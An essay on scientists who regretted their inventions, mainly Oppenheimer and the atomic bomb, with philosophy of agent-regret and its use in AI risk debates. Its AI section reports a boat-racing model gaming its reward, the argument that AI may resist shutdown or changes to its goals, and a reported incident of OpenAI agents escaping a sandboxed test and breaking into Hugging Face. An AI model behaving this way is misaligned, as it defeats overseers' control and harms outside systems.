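# Scientists Who Regretted Their Inventions, and the Use of Their Example in the Debate over AI

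## Why AI researchers are compared with the makers of the atomic bomb

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose research underlies today's artificial intelligence (AI). When people asked him how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reported that he no longer gave that answer by May 2023, when he resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks of AI.

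The comparison has since become common in the debate over AI. It likens people who develop AI to the scientists of the Manhattan Project, in which the United States, with British and Canadian participation, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It often rests on the belief that those scientists, especially Oppenheimer, came to regret what they had made. Writers cite Albert Einstein, Alfred Nobel (the inventor of dynamite) and the fictional Victor Frankenstein for the same purpose.

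In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The science magazine Nautilus remarked that AI scientists seemed to be having "their own Oppenheimer moment". Politicians and executives also use the comparison, with more pride than alarm. The historian Tooze writes in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'") that the Trump White House has linked its Genesis initiative for AI to the Manhattan Project, and finds the link unhelpful. A Mint columnist, in *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, thinks that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, enjoys such comparisons but is more like Dr Frankenstein. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have also likened AI to electricity and the Industrial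 Revolution, and believes that the nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy.

### The bomb, from fission to Oppenheimer's hearing

In the early 1930s leading physicists doubted that anyone would soon put the energy inside atoms to practical use. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) recounts that Ernest Rutherford, who had done much to work out the structure of the atom, called such hopes "moonshine" in 1933, and that Einstein and Niels Bohr also thought the prospect remote. A discovery in Berlin in December 1938 showed that they were wrong. Two radiochemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons (uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei) and found that the uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces. The products weighed less than the original nucleus, and by Einstein's formula E = mc², which equates mass with energy, the missing mass had turned into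 energy. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled the Nazis and was living in Sweden, did the calculations with her nephew Otto Frisch, who named the process fission.

Fission also releases neutrons, usually two for each uranium nucleus that splits. If those neutrons split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, they start a chain reaction. Engineers can use a controlled chain reaction to produce heat and power, but an uncontrolled one could cause a huge explosion.

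The news reached the United States in January 1939. Refugee scientists from Europe, such as the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, were among the most worried, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first and that Hitler would use it. In a letter to President Franklin D. Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, which Szilard helped him draft, Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and urged the government to support research. Roosevelt did not learn of the letter's contents until 11 October, when the economist Alexander Sachs told him about them. He was concerned about funding but was persuaded over breakfast the next day, and by 19 October he had set up a committee to study uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*.

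In July 1941 a British report concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Roosevelt approved production in January 1942, a month after the United States had entered the war. That August the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. General Leslie Groves took command in September, and in November he and his colleagues chose Los Alamos, New Mexico, as the site of the bomb laboratory and Oppenheimer as its director. On 2 December 1942 a team under Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago.

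Much of the remaining work was industrial. A bomb needed either uranium-235, a form that makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium, or plutonium, an element that Glenn Seaborg's group had discovered in 1941. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated the uranium-235, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made the plutonium. According to Gosling, success went from doubtful to probable between the summer of 1944 and the spring of 1945.

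By then the original reason for the work, fear of a German bomb, had weakened. German scientists had researched fission but were little closer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, and an Allied intelligence mission dispelled the fear in 1944. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, but the project continued because Japan was still fighting.

On 16 July 1945, ten weeks after the German surrender, the Los Alamos scientists exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, with a force equal to about 15,000 tons of TNT. Almost 300,000 civilians and about 43,000 soldiers were living in the city, according to the Department of Energy's *The Atomic Bombing of Hiroshima*. The United States dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 14 August. EBSCO's *The Atomic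 Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* puts the death toll at about 80,000 in Hiroshima and nearly 40,000 in Nagasaki, while Blakemore (2023), in *Who is Oppenheimer?*, gives a minimum of 110,000 for the two cities together.

In June 1946 the United States presented a plan for the international control of atomic research, but the Soviet Union opposed it, and by January 1947 the plan was useless. The American monopoly on atomic weapons ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union carried out its first successful test. American officials then had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which draws much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and can be far more powerful than a bomb that works by fission alone. Oppenheimer opposed it. He chaired the main panel of scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project. Development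 went ahead in the 1950s. Tooze dates the start of existential risk in the nuclear arms race to the hydrogen bomb rather than to 1945. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If his dating is right, Oppenheimer advised against the weapon that might threaten humanity's survival, though he had helped to make an earlier one that could destroy cities.

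His opposition made him enemies at a time when many Americans feared Communist infiltration. In 1954, after a hearing into his supposed Communist sympathies, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, and he never returned to government service. He died in 1967. The government reversed the decision in 2022, when officials found that the investigation had been flawed and unlawful.

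### Neural networks and what their makers fear

The technology Hinton is known for has a longer and more gradual history. Metz defines a neural network as a mathematical system that learns skills by analysing data. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the most familiar form of training, a computer feeds the network an example, such as a photograph of a dog, measures how far the network's answer is from the right one, and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can label photographs it was not trained on. Backpropagation is the usual method of calculating how much each connection contributed to the error. Hinton helped to popularise it in the 1980s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023).

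Hinton had taken up neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them. Forty years later he and two students in Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned from thousands of photographs to identify flowers, dogs and cars. Google paid $44 million for the company the three had started, and Sutskever later became chief scientist at OpenAI. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. At about that time Google, OpenAI and others began to train networks on huge amounts of text, which led to chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot develops its skills in training rather than from rules written by programmers, so even its developers cannot tell from the code what a large network will do. Much of the fear about AI starts from this uncertainty.

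According to Galloway (2026) in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Hinton divides the dangers of AI into misuse by people, which he considers urgent, and the longer-term problem of AI systems "taking over". Someone might misuse a capable system to design a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer networks or spread disinformation.

Loss of control takes more explaining, because it can happen without anyone intending harm. Developers train a system towards a measurable goal that approximates what they want, and the system may meet that goal in a way they didn't intend. One OpenAI model, trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, went round in circles hitting the same bonus targets and never finished a race. That was harmless, but the worry concerns much more capable systems. The researchers Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro have pointed out that avoiding shutdown, acquiring computing power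 and resisting changes to one's objectives are useful for almost any goal. A system with an innocent task could therefore come into conflict with a person who tried to turn it off. Hinton's version, in the headline of Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, is that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Despite the word "want", the argument does not depend on the system being conscious, as Nautilus notes.

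In 2023 hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement put AI in the same class of danger as nuclear weapons, though it did not compare the development of AI with the history of the bomb.

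The fear of losing control of AI became less abstract in July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test environment meant to have no internet connection and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information they could use in the test. Sceptics of the wider predictions reply that technology leaders exaggerate the danger to advertise their products or to invite regulation that suits them, and that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias, misinformation and damage to mental health. The breach is good evidence that agents can go well beyond their instructions, but much weaker evidence about extinction. The charge of salesmanship fits chief executives better than it fits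 Coxon, who had given up his job.

### What people infer from the comparison

People who compare AI to the atomic bomb usually draw conclusions about how dangerous AI is, what responsibilities its makers have, and what will happen next. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and any one could be sound even if the others are not.

The comparison is used to argue that a technology is probably dangerous if its makers come to regret it, because they know it better than anyone else. Makers here are the people who discovered, invented or built the technology, or who led the work. Their regret also seems sincere, since disowning a life's work hurts their pride and may lose them money. Kennedy (2026) partly follows this reasoning in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, calling the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "astonishing admissions",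 especially because of who is making them. Amodei continues to build AI while warning about it, however, which is not the same as regretting it. How much a maker's regret proves depends on how often the makers of harmless things feel it too, whether we hear about the makers who regret nothing, and whether the regret was real. Blakemore finds that whether Oppenheimer truly regretted the bomb is a complicated question.

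The comparison with the atomic bomb's makers can support a conclusion about AI researchers' duties even if AI is less dangerous than they fear. In this argument, scientists' regret matters as a sign that they had a choice and bear some responsibility for how they used it. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in December 2026, draws the lesson from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence, and that a profound moral and political responsibility comes with it. The usual reply is that somebody else would have done the work, which Hinton has called "the normal excuse". Whether that reply succeeds depends partly on how soon someone else would have done it, and partly on whether a person is still responsible for an act that others were ready to commit.

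The remaining conclusion is a forecast of the course of AI based on the history of nuclear weapons, and it depends little on how the bomb's makers felt. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) asks why people go on building something they think might destroy civilisation, and looks for answers in Richard Rhodes's history of the making of the bomb. He finds that the physicists' reasons sound much like those of AI developers today, and concludes that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) will very likely be built if it is technically possible. He acknowledges that history does not repeat itself exactly, and adds that the bomb has not wiped out humanity so far and has plausibly made another world war less likely, so the same precedent can also support optimism.

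The lesson a forecaster draws from the atomic bomb depends largely on the year they start from. Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter to Roosevelt suggests that fear of a rival will overcome almost any scruple, and people who speak of an AI race between the United States and China have that part of the story in mind. By 1944, however, the Allies had learned that Germany was barely in the race.

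## What it means to regret an invention

A scientist who says he regrets an invention may mean any of several things, and it is easy to mistake one for another. Suppose a physicist joined the Manhattan Project in 1943 because he feared a German bomb, and said after the war that he regretted it. He might have meant that he wished the United States had not bombed Hiroshima, or that his part in the bombing pained him. He might have believed that he had done wrong. Or he might have meant only that he would have stayed at his university if he had known how little progress the Germans had made.

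### Kinds of regret

Outcome regret is the wish that something had turned out otherwise. The philosopher Bernard Williams describes its characteristic thought as "how much better if it had been otherwise", and anyone who knows of an event can think this, even if they had no part in it. The regret need not concern human actions. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, points out that someone may regret that the summer was hot, or that nobody can square the circle. People can also regret an event while valuing what came of it. A man may regret his family's expulsion from Russia although he would not otherwise have been born. He wishes the good could have come without the bad. A chemist whose fertiliser also serves as an explosive could feel the same way.

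Agent-regret is Williams's term for the regret a person feels at having brought something about, even without fault. People can feel it only about their own actions or actions in which they consider themselves participants. Participation matters for inventions because a large project has thousands of participants, most of whom make a small part. *Feeling Responsible* describes a related emotion in people who bear no responsibility for a harm but feel implicated in it through their social connection to whoever did it, as a bomb designer's former teacher might.

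Remorse is regret joined to the belief that one acted wrongly. In Sussman's account, the remorseful person also accepts an obligation to apologise, make amends or submit to punishment. Guilt is very similar, though he thinks remorse focuses on the act and guilt on oneself.

Conditional regret has the form "had I known X, I would not have done it". If nobody could have known X at the time, the speaker can stand by the original decision, but if anyone who asked would have found out, the speaker comes close to admitting fault. The claim is also hard to check, because it is about what a person would have done in circumstances that never arose.

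A maker can warn that harm may come without regretting anything. An engineer who designed a bridge for light traffic, for example, can warn the town against sending lorries across it and still be proud of the bridge.

People often feel several of these emotions at once. *Cousins of Regret* accepts that we can often tell regret, remorse, shame and guilt apart, but doubts that the differences are very deep, either psychologically or morally. If the differences are shallow, the terms are more useful for classifying what inventors say than for identifying what they feel.

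### Williams's lorry driver

Williams introduced agent-regret in his essay "Moral Luck" (1976), with the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab may be horrified, but the driver will feel something that the passenger does not, because he killed the child. His friends will rightly tell him that it was not his fault. Yet Williams thinks that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. He calls it "a kind of insanity never to experience sentiments of this kind" towards anyone.

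Agent-regret also shows in what the driver wants to do, such as make amends to the family. Williams tests for this by supposing that an insurer compensates the family and that somebody else has paid the premiums. If this news settles the driver's unease, he sees the death as a loss he could fairly have been asked to bear, and he does not feel agent-regret. If he still thinks he must do something himself, he probably does feel it.

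An inventor is usually less directly connected to the harm than the driver who killed the child, because other people decide how to use the invention. Williams's account still covers the inventor, since it extends to almost anything that a person caused by doing something intentionally. Unlike the driver, who had no idea that anything bad would happen, a weapons scientist knows what a weapon is for.

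That second difference brings some makers closer to people who face a hard choice. Wojtowicz, in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, cites Marcia Baron's "Remorse and Agent-Regret" (1988) for the point that agent-regret arises from hard choices as well as from bad luck. People facing a hard choice know beforehand that whatever they do will be lamentable. Agamemnon, in the Greek legend, has to sacrifice his daughter or abandon his war. A physicist who dreaded building an atomic bomb, but dreaded even more that Hitler would have one first, was more like Agamemnon than like the driver. Williams holds that people in this position can regret what they did without wishing, all things considered, that they had done something else. *Reasons for Regret* disagrees with him about the central thought of agent-regret, which it takes to be "how much better if I had done otherwise". That would make it harder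 to attribute agent-regret to a maker who would do the same again.

Wojtowicz argues that agent-regret does not require regret about the result. He imagines a rifleman in a firing squad who believes that the convict deserved to die, but regrets having killed him. The example draws on the practice of loading one rifle with a blank, which lets each member of the squad hope that he did not fire a fatal shot. The blank would be no comfort if the execution itself troubled them. A bomb designer could likewise believe that dropping the bomb was right and still wish that somebody else had designed it. Agent-regret alone therefore does not show that a maker thinks the result was bad.

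### Luck and blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines moral luck as a case where we can correctly judge a person morally even though a significant part of what we judge depends on factors beyond their control. Williams coined the phrase, and Thomas Nagel wrote the companion paper to Williams's essay. In the later version, *Moral Luck* (Nagel, 1979), Nagel argues that the faultless driver is not yet a case of moral bad luck because, although he will feel terrible, he has nothing to reproach himself for.

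Nagel then supposes that the driver had neglected to have his brakes checked. If no child runs into the road, he has reason to blame himself only slightly. If a child does, and the bad brakes contribute to her death, he will blame himself for the death. His negligence is the same either way, and he has no control over whether a child runs into the road. Nagel observes that in cases like this we seem to judge culpability as the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. A terrible outcome therefore magnifies a small fault, but if there is no fault, the product is zero whatever the outcome.

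The formula works less well for decisions under uncertainty, where the result can turn praise into blame. Williams's example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons people with claims on him to paint. Williams thinks only success could justify the choice, and the painter cannot know in advance whether he will succeed. Nagel's examples include Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement with Hitler in 1938. If Hitler had died of a heart attack after occupying the Sudetenland, the agreement would still have betrayed the Czechs, but it would not have been the great moral disaster it became. In such cases, Nagel writes, "how things turn out determines what he has done". The decision to join the Manhattan Project was arguably one of these cases. If the German programme had been as advanced as the refugees feared, we might judge those who joined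 more kindly, although they would have made the same choice on the same information.

Nagel finds it plausible that people are not to blame for what they cannot control, but he observes that our ordinary judgements constantly violate that principle. He offers no solution to this conflict. In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor keep the principle and deny that luck in results changes how much blame a person deserves.

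Susan Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, also holds that equal fault deserves equal blame, but thinks this leaves something out. She imagines two drivers who neglected their brakes and so raised their risk of an accident by ten per cent. One kills a child, while the other gets home safely, reads about the accident and has his brakes repaired. People will blame the first driver more, and Wolf can explain much of this without supposing that he deserves more blame. We seldom hear of negligence that does no harm, and when we see harm we tend to suspect negligence. Shock and grief also make us more inclined to blame. The same explanations apply to inventors, whose conduct attracts far more scrutiny once their inventions have killed somebody.

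Even so, Wolf thinks we would be appalled if the first driver felt no worse than the second. She believes there is a nameless virtue of taking more responsibility for the effects of one's actions than others could justly assign. Somebody with this virtue offers to pay for a vase they broke even if it is unclear whose fault it was. The driver who killed the child should therefore feel more and do more than the other, though he deserves no more blame.

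Wolf thinks it is "too neat" to match guilt to fault and agent-regret to harm, as if a person could feel the right amount of each. She accepts that guilt suits a careless act that happens to hurt nobody, and that agent-regret may suit harm without fault. But when a careless act does cause harm, the two feelings mix and nobody can separate them. An inventor who was somewhat careless may therefore be unable to tell how much of their distress is guilt.

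### Is it irrational to feel agent-regret without fault?

The objection to agent-regret starts from the same principle about control. The careful driver and his passenger are equally faultless, and only bad luck made one of them the child's killer. Agent-regret involves self-reproach and a desire to make amends, which seem to make sense only for someone who is responsible. On this view, the driver should feel only outcome regret, as the passenger does.

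According to Wojtowicz, several philosophers, including Enoch and Marmor, hold that people feel agent-regret only if they think they were, or might have been, at fault. He disagrees, because a driver can quickly confirm that he was driving safely and still feel differently from a bystander.

Sussman shows that a critic could call agent-regret irrational and still distrust a driver who felt none. Most people are biased in their own favour, so a decent driver will take seriously the possibility that he was at fault until someone less biased has cleared him. He also has reason to err on the side of apologising, since withholding an apology he owes is worse than offering one he doesn't. And if the parents blamed him in the first days, it would be cruel to argue with them. On this view, agent-regret is a mistake that good people make, and their friends are right to talk them out of it eventually.

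Other replies defend the feeling itself. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* treats it as part of a social practice that helps people deal with bad luck. *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* challenges the idea that the main point of regret is to keep us from repeating poor decisions. If that were its point, a driver who had made no poor decision would have nothing to regret. The paper argues that Williams identified another way of assessing past actions, one that does not depend on what a person could and should have considered at the time.

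Wolf's unnamed virtue might also serve as a defence, but Sussman objects that it leaves out the self-reproach and the urge to make amends. Without them, the driver feels only a personal form of outcome regret, which his family could share by wishing he had not been the one driving. Sussman's own defence begins just before the collision, when the driver is an innocent threat to the child. Another motorist who rammed the lorry to save her might be within his rights, even though the driver had done nothing wrong. Luck has made the driver and the child's family enemies. Afterwards they need a way to acknowledge that they are no longer enemies, and because no ritual exists for this, they borrow the rituals of apology and forgiveness.

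This fits the driver better than it fits most inventors, who may be far away or dead when somebody uses what they made. The point about bias applies more easily, because inventors also judge their own case and their claim that "it was not my fault" needs checking. We can still interpret a maker's regret without settling the dispute. Critics think a blameless maker who feels agent-regret is confused, and defenders think the feeling is reasonable, but both accept that a blameless maker can feel it, so it is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

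### Four questions to ask of a maker's statement

These distinctions suggest four questions to ask when a maker expresses regret.

1. What does the maker regret? It may be the discovery, the building, the use or a failure to speak. Makers who regret only the use, and had no say in it, may feel nothing beyond outcome regret.
2. Would the maker act otherwise knowing only what they knew then? If not, they stand by the decision, which is roughly how Hinton has described his own regret about AI.
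3. Does the maker accept blame? Remorse requires it and agent-regret does not.
4. Has the harm happened, or does the maker only fear it? Without the child's death, as Wojtowicz points out, the careful driver has done nothing to regret. A maker who only fears harm may be giving a warning, but can also feel remorse for having taken the risk, just as a drunk driver can after getting home safely.

Two hypothetical chemists, Adler and Brandt, work in different countries and independently make the same compound to kill insects in grain stores. Each tests it thoroughly, publishes the results and asks the authorities whether it could be used as a weapon. The authorities say it could not. Some years later an army seizes the factory in Adler's country and releases the compound over a town, killing two thousand people, while in Brandt's country it is still used only on insects.

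Adler says she wishes she had never made the compound. She regrets the attack most, but it also torments her that the compound was hers. She does not accept blame, and she would make it again knowing only what she knew then. If she had foreseen the attack, she would have burned her notes. Her regret is therefore agent-regret combined with conditional regret, and it can be entirely sincere even though she did nothing wrong. If she gives her royalties to the survivors after the government has compensated them, she passes Williams's insurance test.

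Brandt reads about the attack and is sorry for the dead, as any reader would be. He does not regret what he did, because his compound has saved a great deal of grain. But he now knows the harm it can do, and he urges his government to guard its stocks, even though the publicity reduces his sales. His warning is sincere, and his lack of regret is no reason to doubt it.

The two chemists took the same care, and neither deserves blame. The compound is equally poisonous in both countries. Anyone who judged the danger by how the chemists felt about their work would think Adler's version was worse than Brandt's, when the only difference is what an army did with it. The attack itself is the best evidence of the danger, and both chemists know about it.

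Small changes to the story alter the answers. If both chemists had skipped the safety tests, and proper tests would have kept the compound off the market, they would be equally at fault. Adler would have reason to feel remorse over two thousand deaths, while Brandt might never think about it again. Or suppose officers had visited Adler's laboratory a year before the attack, and she had guessed why they came and told nobody. She might still stand by her decision to make the compound and feel remorse only for her silence. In that case, "I wish I had never made it" would be a misleading account of her regret.

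## What Oppenheimer said about the bomb

Oppenheimer wrote no memoir and seldom explained his motives, even to colleagues. His papers at the Library of Congress fill 117 feet of containers, but Hijiya (2000), in *The Gita of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, found few items in which Oppenheimer tried to explain his actions. Researchers have to judge whether he regretted the bomb from official documents, speeches, interviews and other people's memories, and some of his most famous remarks have the weakest sources.

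### The summer of 1945

In 1945 Oppenheimer sat on a Scientific Panel with Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence. It advised the Interim Committee, a civilian group that in turn advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, on the bomb. On 16 June Oppenheimer signed the Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The Panel reported that scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others stressed the American lives that an immediate attack could save. The Panel leaned towards the second group. Its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used, and said they had no special competence in political or military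 problems.

This document is the most reliable item in the record. Oppenheimer signed it before anyone knew how the war would end, and the original is in the US National Archives. The Panel rejected the argument of the Franck Report, written by scientists in Chicago, and on 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the Panel. According to Gosling, the committee wanted the bomb used as soon as possible and without warning.

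The Panel may have had less influence than this suggests. In a 1960 interview (Cahn 1960, *J. Robert Oppenheimer*), Oppenheimer recalled that the committee had made its recommendation before it consulted the scientists, and had taken their agreement for granted. He thought the Panel might have met on 10 July, over three weeks after it actually did, but he summarised its advice accurately.

On the night of the Hiroshima bombing, Oppenheimer announced the news to a cheering crowd in the Los Alamos auditorium. The sociologist Charles Thorpe notes in *The author of 'Oppenheimer'* (2023) that Christopher Nolan based the scene in *Oppenheimer* on a description in the biography *American Prometheus*. Oppenheimer reportedly said that his only regret was not having had the bomb in time to use it against Germany. The remark comes from a listener's later memory, so it is poor evidence of his exact words.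 If he did say it, he was regretting the bomb's timing rather than his part in building it.

His public and official statements soon became darker. On 17 August, three days after Japan surrendered, the Panel wrote to Stimson about future weapons and national security (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*). According to Teaching American History, a letter that Oppenheimer sent to Stimson at about this time expressed growing concern about the consequences of atomic weapons. In October, according to Japan Today, he said that the peoples of the world "must unite or they will perish". Time reported that when a reporter asked him about the bomb's limitations, he said scientists could make bombs more terrible and could make a lot of them. These statements are all warnings, and none expresses regret for the work at Los Alamos.

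### "Blood on my hands"

On 25 October 1945 Oppenheimer met President Truman in the Oval Office. He wanted international control of atomic energy and feared an arms race with the Soviet Union. In the familiar story, Oppenheimer says he has blood on his hands, and the disgusted president orders that nobody bring him back. This story is probably the most popular evidence of his remorse. However, no recording of the meeting exists. The historian Bill Black has compared the surviving accounts in *Blood on Our Hands*, published in Contingent Magazine.

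Truman gave the first account of his meeting with Oppenheimer. On 7 May 1946 he sent Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, a letter in which Oppenheimer had criticised a plan to test atomic bombs on ships. In a covering memo, Truman complained about the "cry baby" scientist who had come to his office some months earlier. That December he told the story to the new Atomic Energy Commission, and its chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote it down in his journal the same night.

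The other accounts appeared more than twenty years later. Nuel Davis, Peter Michelmore and Peter Goodchild included the meeting in biographies without footnotes. Acheson described it to the New York Times in 1969. The historian Paul Boyer relied mainly on an interview with Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project in Chicago.

| Account | What Oppenheimer said | What Truman replied to him |
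|---|---|---|
| Truman's memo, May 1946 | His hands "had blood on them" | — |
| Lilienthal's journal, December 1946 | "I have blood on my hands" | The blood was on Truman's hands: "let me worry about that" |
| Davis, 1968 | "I feel we have blood on our hands" | "It'll all come out in the wash" |
| Michelmore, 1969 | "I feel I have blood on my hands" | Offered him a handkerchief, then told him not to worry |
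| Acheson, 1969 | "I have blood on my hands" | — |
| Goodchild, 1981 | "I have blood on my hands" | — |
| Boyer, 1985, from Lapp | Some atomic scientists felt they had blood on their hands | Offered him a handkerchief |

Seven accounts agree about the blood, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The first two come from Truman, who was annoyed with Oppenheimer when he wrote the 1946 memo. Acheson claimed to have accompanied Oppenheimer to the meeting, but he was probably not there. Truman's appointment calendar lists only Oppenheimer and Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he had gone with Patterson. In the memo, Truman described the meeting to Acheson as if Acheson had not been there.

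Black thinks that Acheson heard the story from Truman months afterwards and, over years of retelling, merged that conversation with the meeting. Goodchild and Boyer both gave Acheson a part in the meeting, so their versions probably come from his. Davis had interviewed Oppenheimer, so his version may be the only one that preserves Oppenheimer's side, and in it Truman sounds almost kind. Black doubts that Truman offered a handkerchief, which Truman mentioned in neither of his 1946 accounts.

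Truman's parting insult then changed in translation. Acheson quoted him as calling Oppenheimer "that damn fool", who "didn't set that bomb off", and as complaining about "sniveling". In 1970 the French historian Jean-Jacques Salomon translated the passage into French for a footnote. The editors of *History in Quotations* (2004) apparently took it from Salomon, or from someone who had copied him, and translated it back into English. "That damn fool" became a "fucking cretin", "sniveling" became "weepiness", and "didn't set that bomb off" became "didn't drop the bomb". This version reached a Wikiquote discussion page in 2021. In March 2023 a tweet quoting it received 1.7 million views, and many people admired Truman's bluntness because of words he had never used.

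Oppenheimer probably did wring his hands and say something about blood, but it is less clear whose hands he meant. Black points out that he sometimes attributed his own thoughts to other people, as he did in the letter that annoyed Truman, so he may have said that some scientists felt they had blood on their hands. If he said "I", he was expressing agent-regret and perhaps remorse. If he said "we", he may have included the president, which would help explain why Truman was so irritated. He does not say in any of the versions that he should not have built the bomb.

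### From "known sin" to "technically sweet"

Eight days after the meeting, on 2 November 1945, Oppenheimer spoke to the scientists at Los Alamos about why they had done the work. According to the text on Speakola, he said that some were motivated by curiosity and some by a sense of adventure, "and rightly so" in both cases. He also said that some had argued that the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it. Hijiya quotes another line from the speech, in which Oppenheimer says a scientist believes that "it is good to find out how the world works".

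Later that month he published an article with a very different tone, calling atomic weapons instruments "of aggression, of surprise, and of terror" and describing Japan as already "essentially defeated" when the United States bombed Hiroshima. The two statements are compatible, because a person may defend research and still be appalled by its use. The article is harder to reconcile with the advice he had signed in June.

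The best-known line from these years comes from a 1947 lecture, in which he said that "the physicists have known sin" and that this was a knowledge they could not lose. The wording is reliable because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed the lecture in March 1948. He was speaking of physicists in general and did not say they should have refused the work, though the line sounds like remorse. In CBS News' *Watch Oppenheimer discuss use of the atomic bomb in 1965 interview*, he spoke of a "sin of pride" and said that scientists should feel uneasy about having left the study of nature "to change the course of human history". That confession is more about power than about killing, and he may have meant the same in 1947. The mathematician John von Neumann was unimpressed by the 1947 line and remarked that some people "profess guilt to claim credit for the sin".

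In October 1949 the advisory committee that Oppenheimer chaired opposed the hydrogen bomb, partly because it would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. The committee was warning about a weapon that nobody had built, but its comparison also implied that the atomic bomb, whose use Oppenheimer had recommended, had already carried that policy some way. The quotation comes from the committee's official report, so it is good evidence of a collective position but weaker evidence of Oppenheimer's private feelings.

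He was also talking about the hydrogen bomb when he made the "technically sweet" remark, at his security hearing in April 1954. He was explaining why he and his fellow advisers had changed their attitude once a workable design appeared in 1951. When you see something technically sweet, he said, you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success". He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb, which he did not think anybody had opposed making, although there had been some debate about what to do with it afterwards. He could not imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known then what it learned by early 1951.

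Hinton's paraphrase left out the part about arguing afterwards, which contained most of the unease in Oppenheimer's remark. Oppenheimer was describing how scientists behave, without saying that they behave well. His description was not quite accurate, since he recalled in 1960 that one man, who later succeeded him as director of Los Alamos, had begged on principle not to be sent there.

The hearing transcript is a good but imperfect source. The government published it with cuts in 1954 and later declassified the full text, which contains at least one known transcription error, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*. The setting is a more serious problem, because Oppenheimer was testifying before a board that suspected his motives for opposing the hydrogen bomb, and it suited him to present his change of mind as a technical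 matter.

### The 1960 interview and the visit to Japan

In February 1960 the journalist Robert Cahn interviewed Oppenheimer for a Saturday Evening Post article about the Trinity test, but the article quoted Oppenheimer directly only once. Researchers needed permission from Oppenheimer's family to read the interview transcript until April 2026, when the American Institute of Physics opened it to the public together with interviews from 1963 and 1966.

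Cahn asked whether Oppenheimer might have given different advice had he known more about Japan. Oppenheimer said the Panel had been "prisoners of the view" that only an invasion, or something on that scale, would make Japan give up in 1945. He learned only much later that Japan had tried to negotiate through the Soviet Union, and that its cabinet had been finely balanced between war and peace. With his present view of the Japanese government, "which may be wrong too", he would at least have favoured a much more explicit warning. He thought he would also have "tried to get a negotiated peace without the use of the bomb". He would have wanted a better demonstration than Trinity, perhaps over an evacuated industrial area.

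This regret about the use of the bomb is almost purely conditional. In the same answer, Oppenheimer also criticized the government in a way that does not depend on hindsight. He said that even if one accepted everything people wrongly believed in 1945, the Allied warning to Japan should not have been so vague that nobody evacuated the target cities. It is unclear how far he included himself in this criticism, because he also said that it "never was our decision, anyway".

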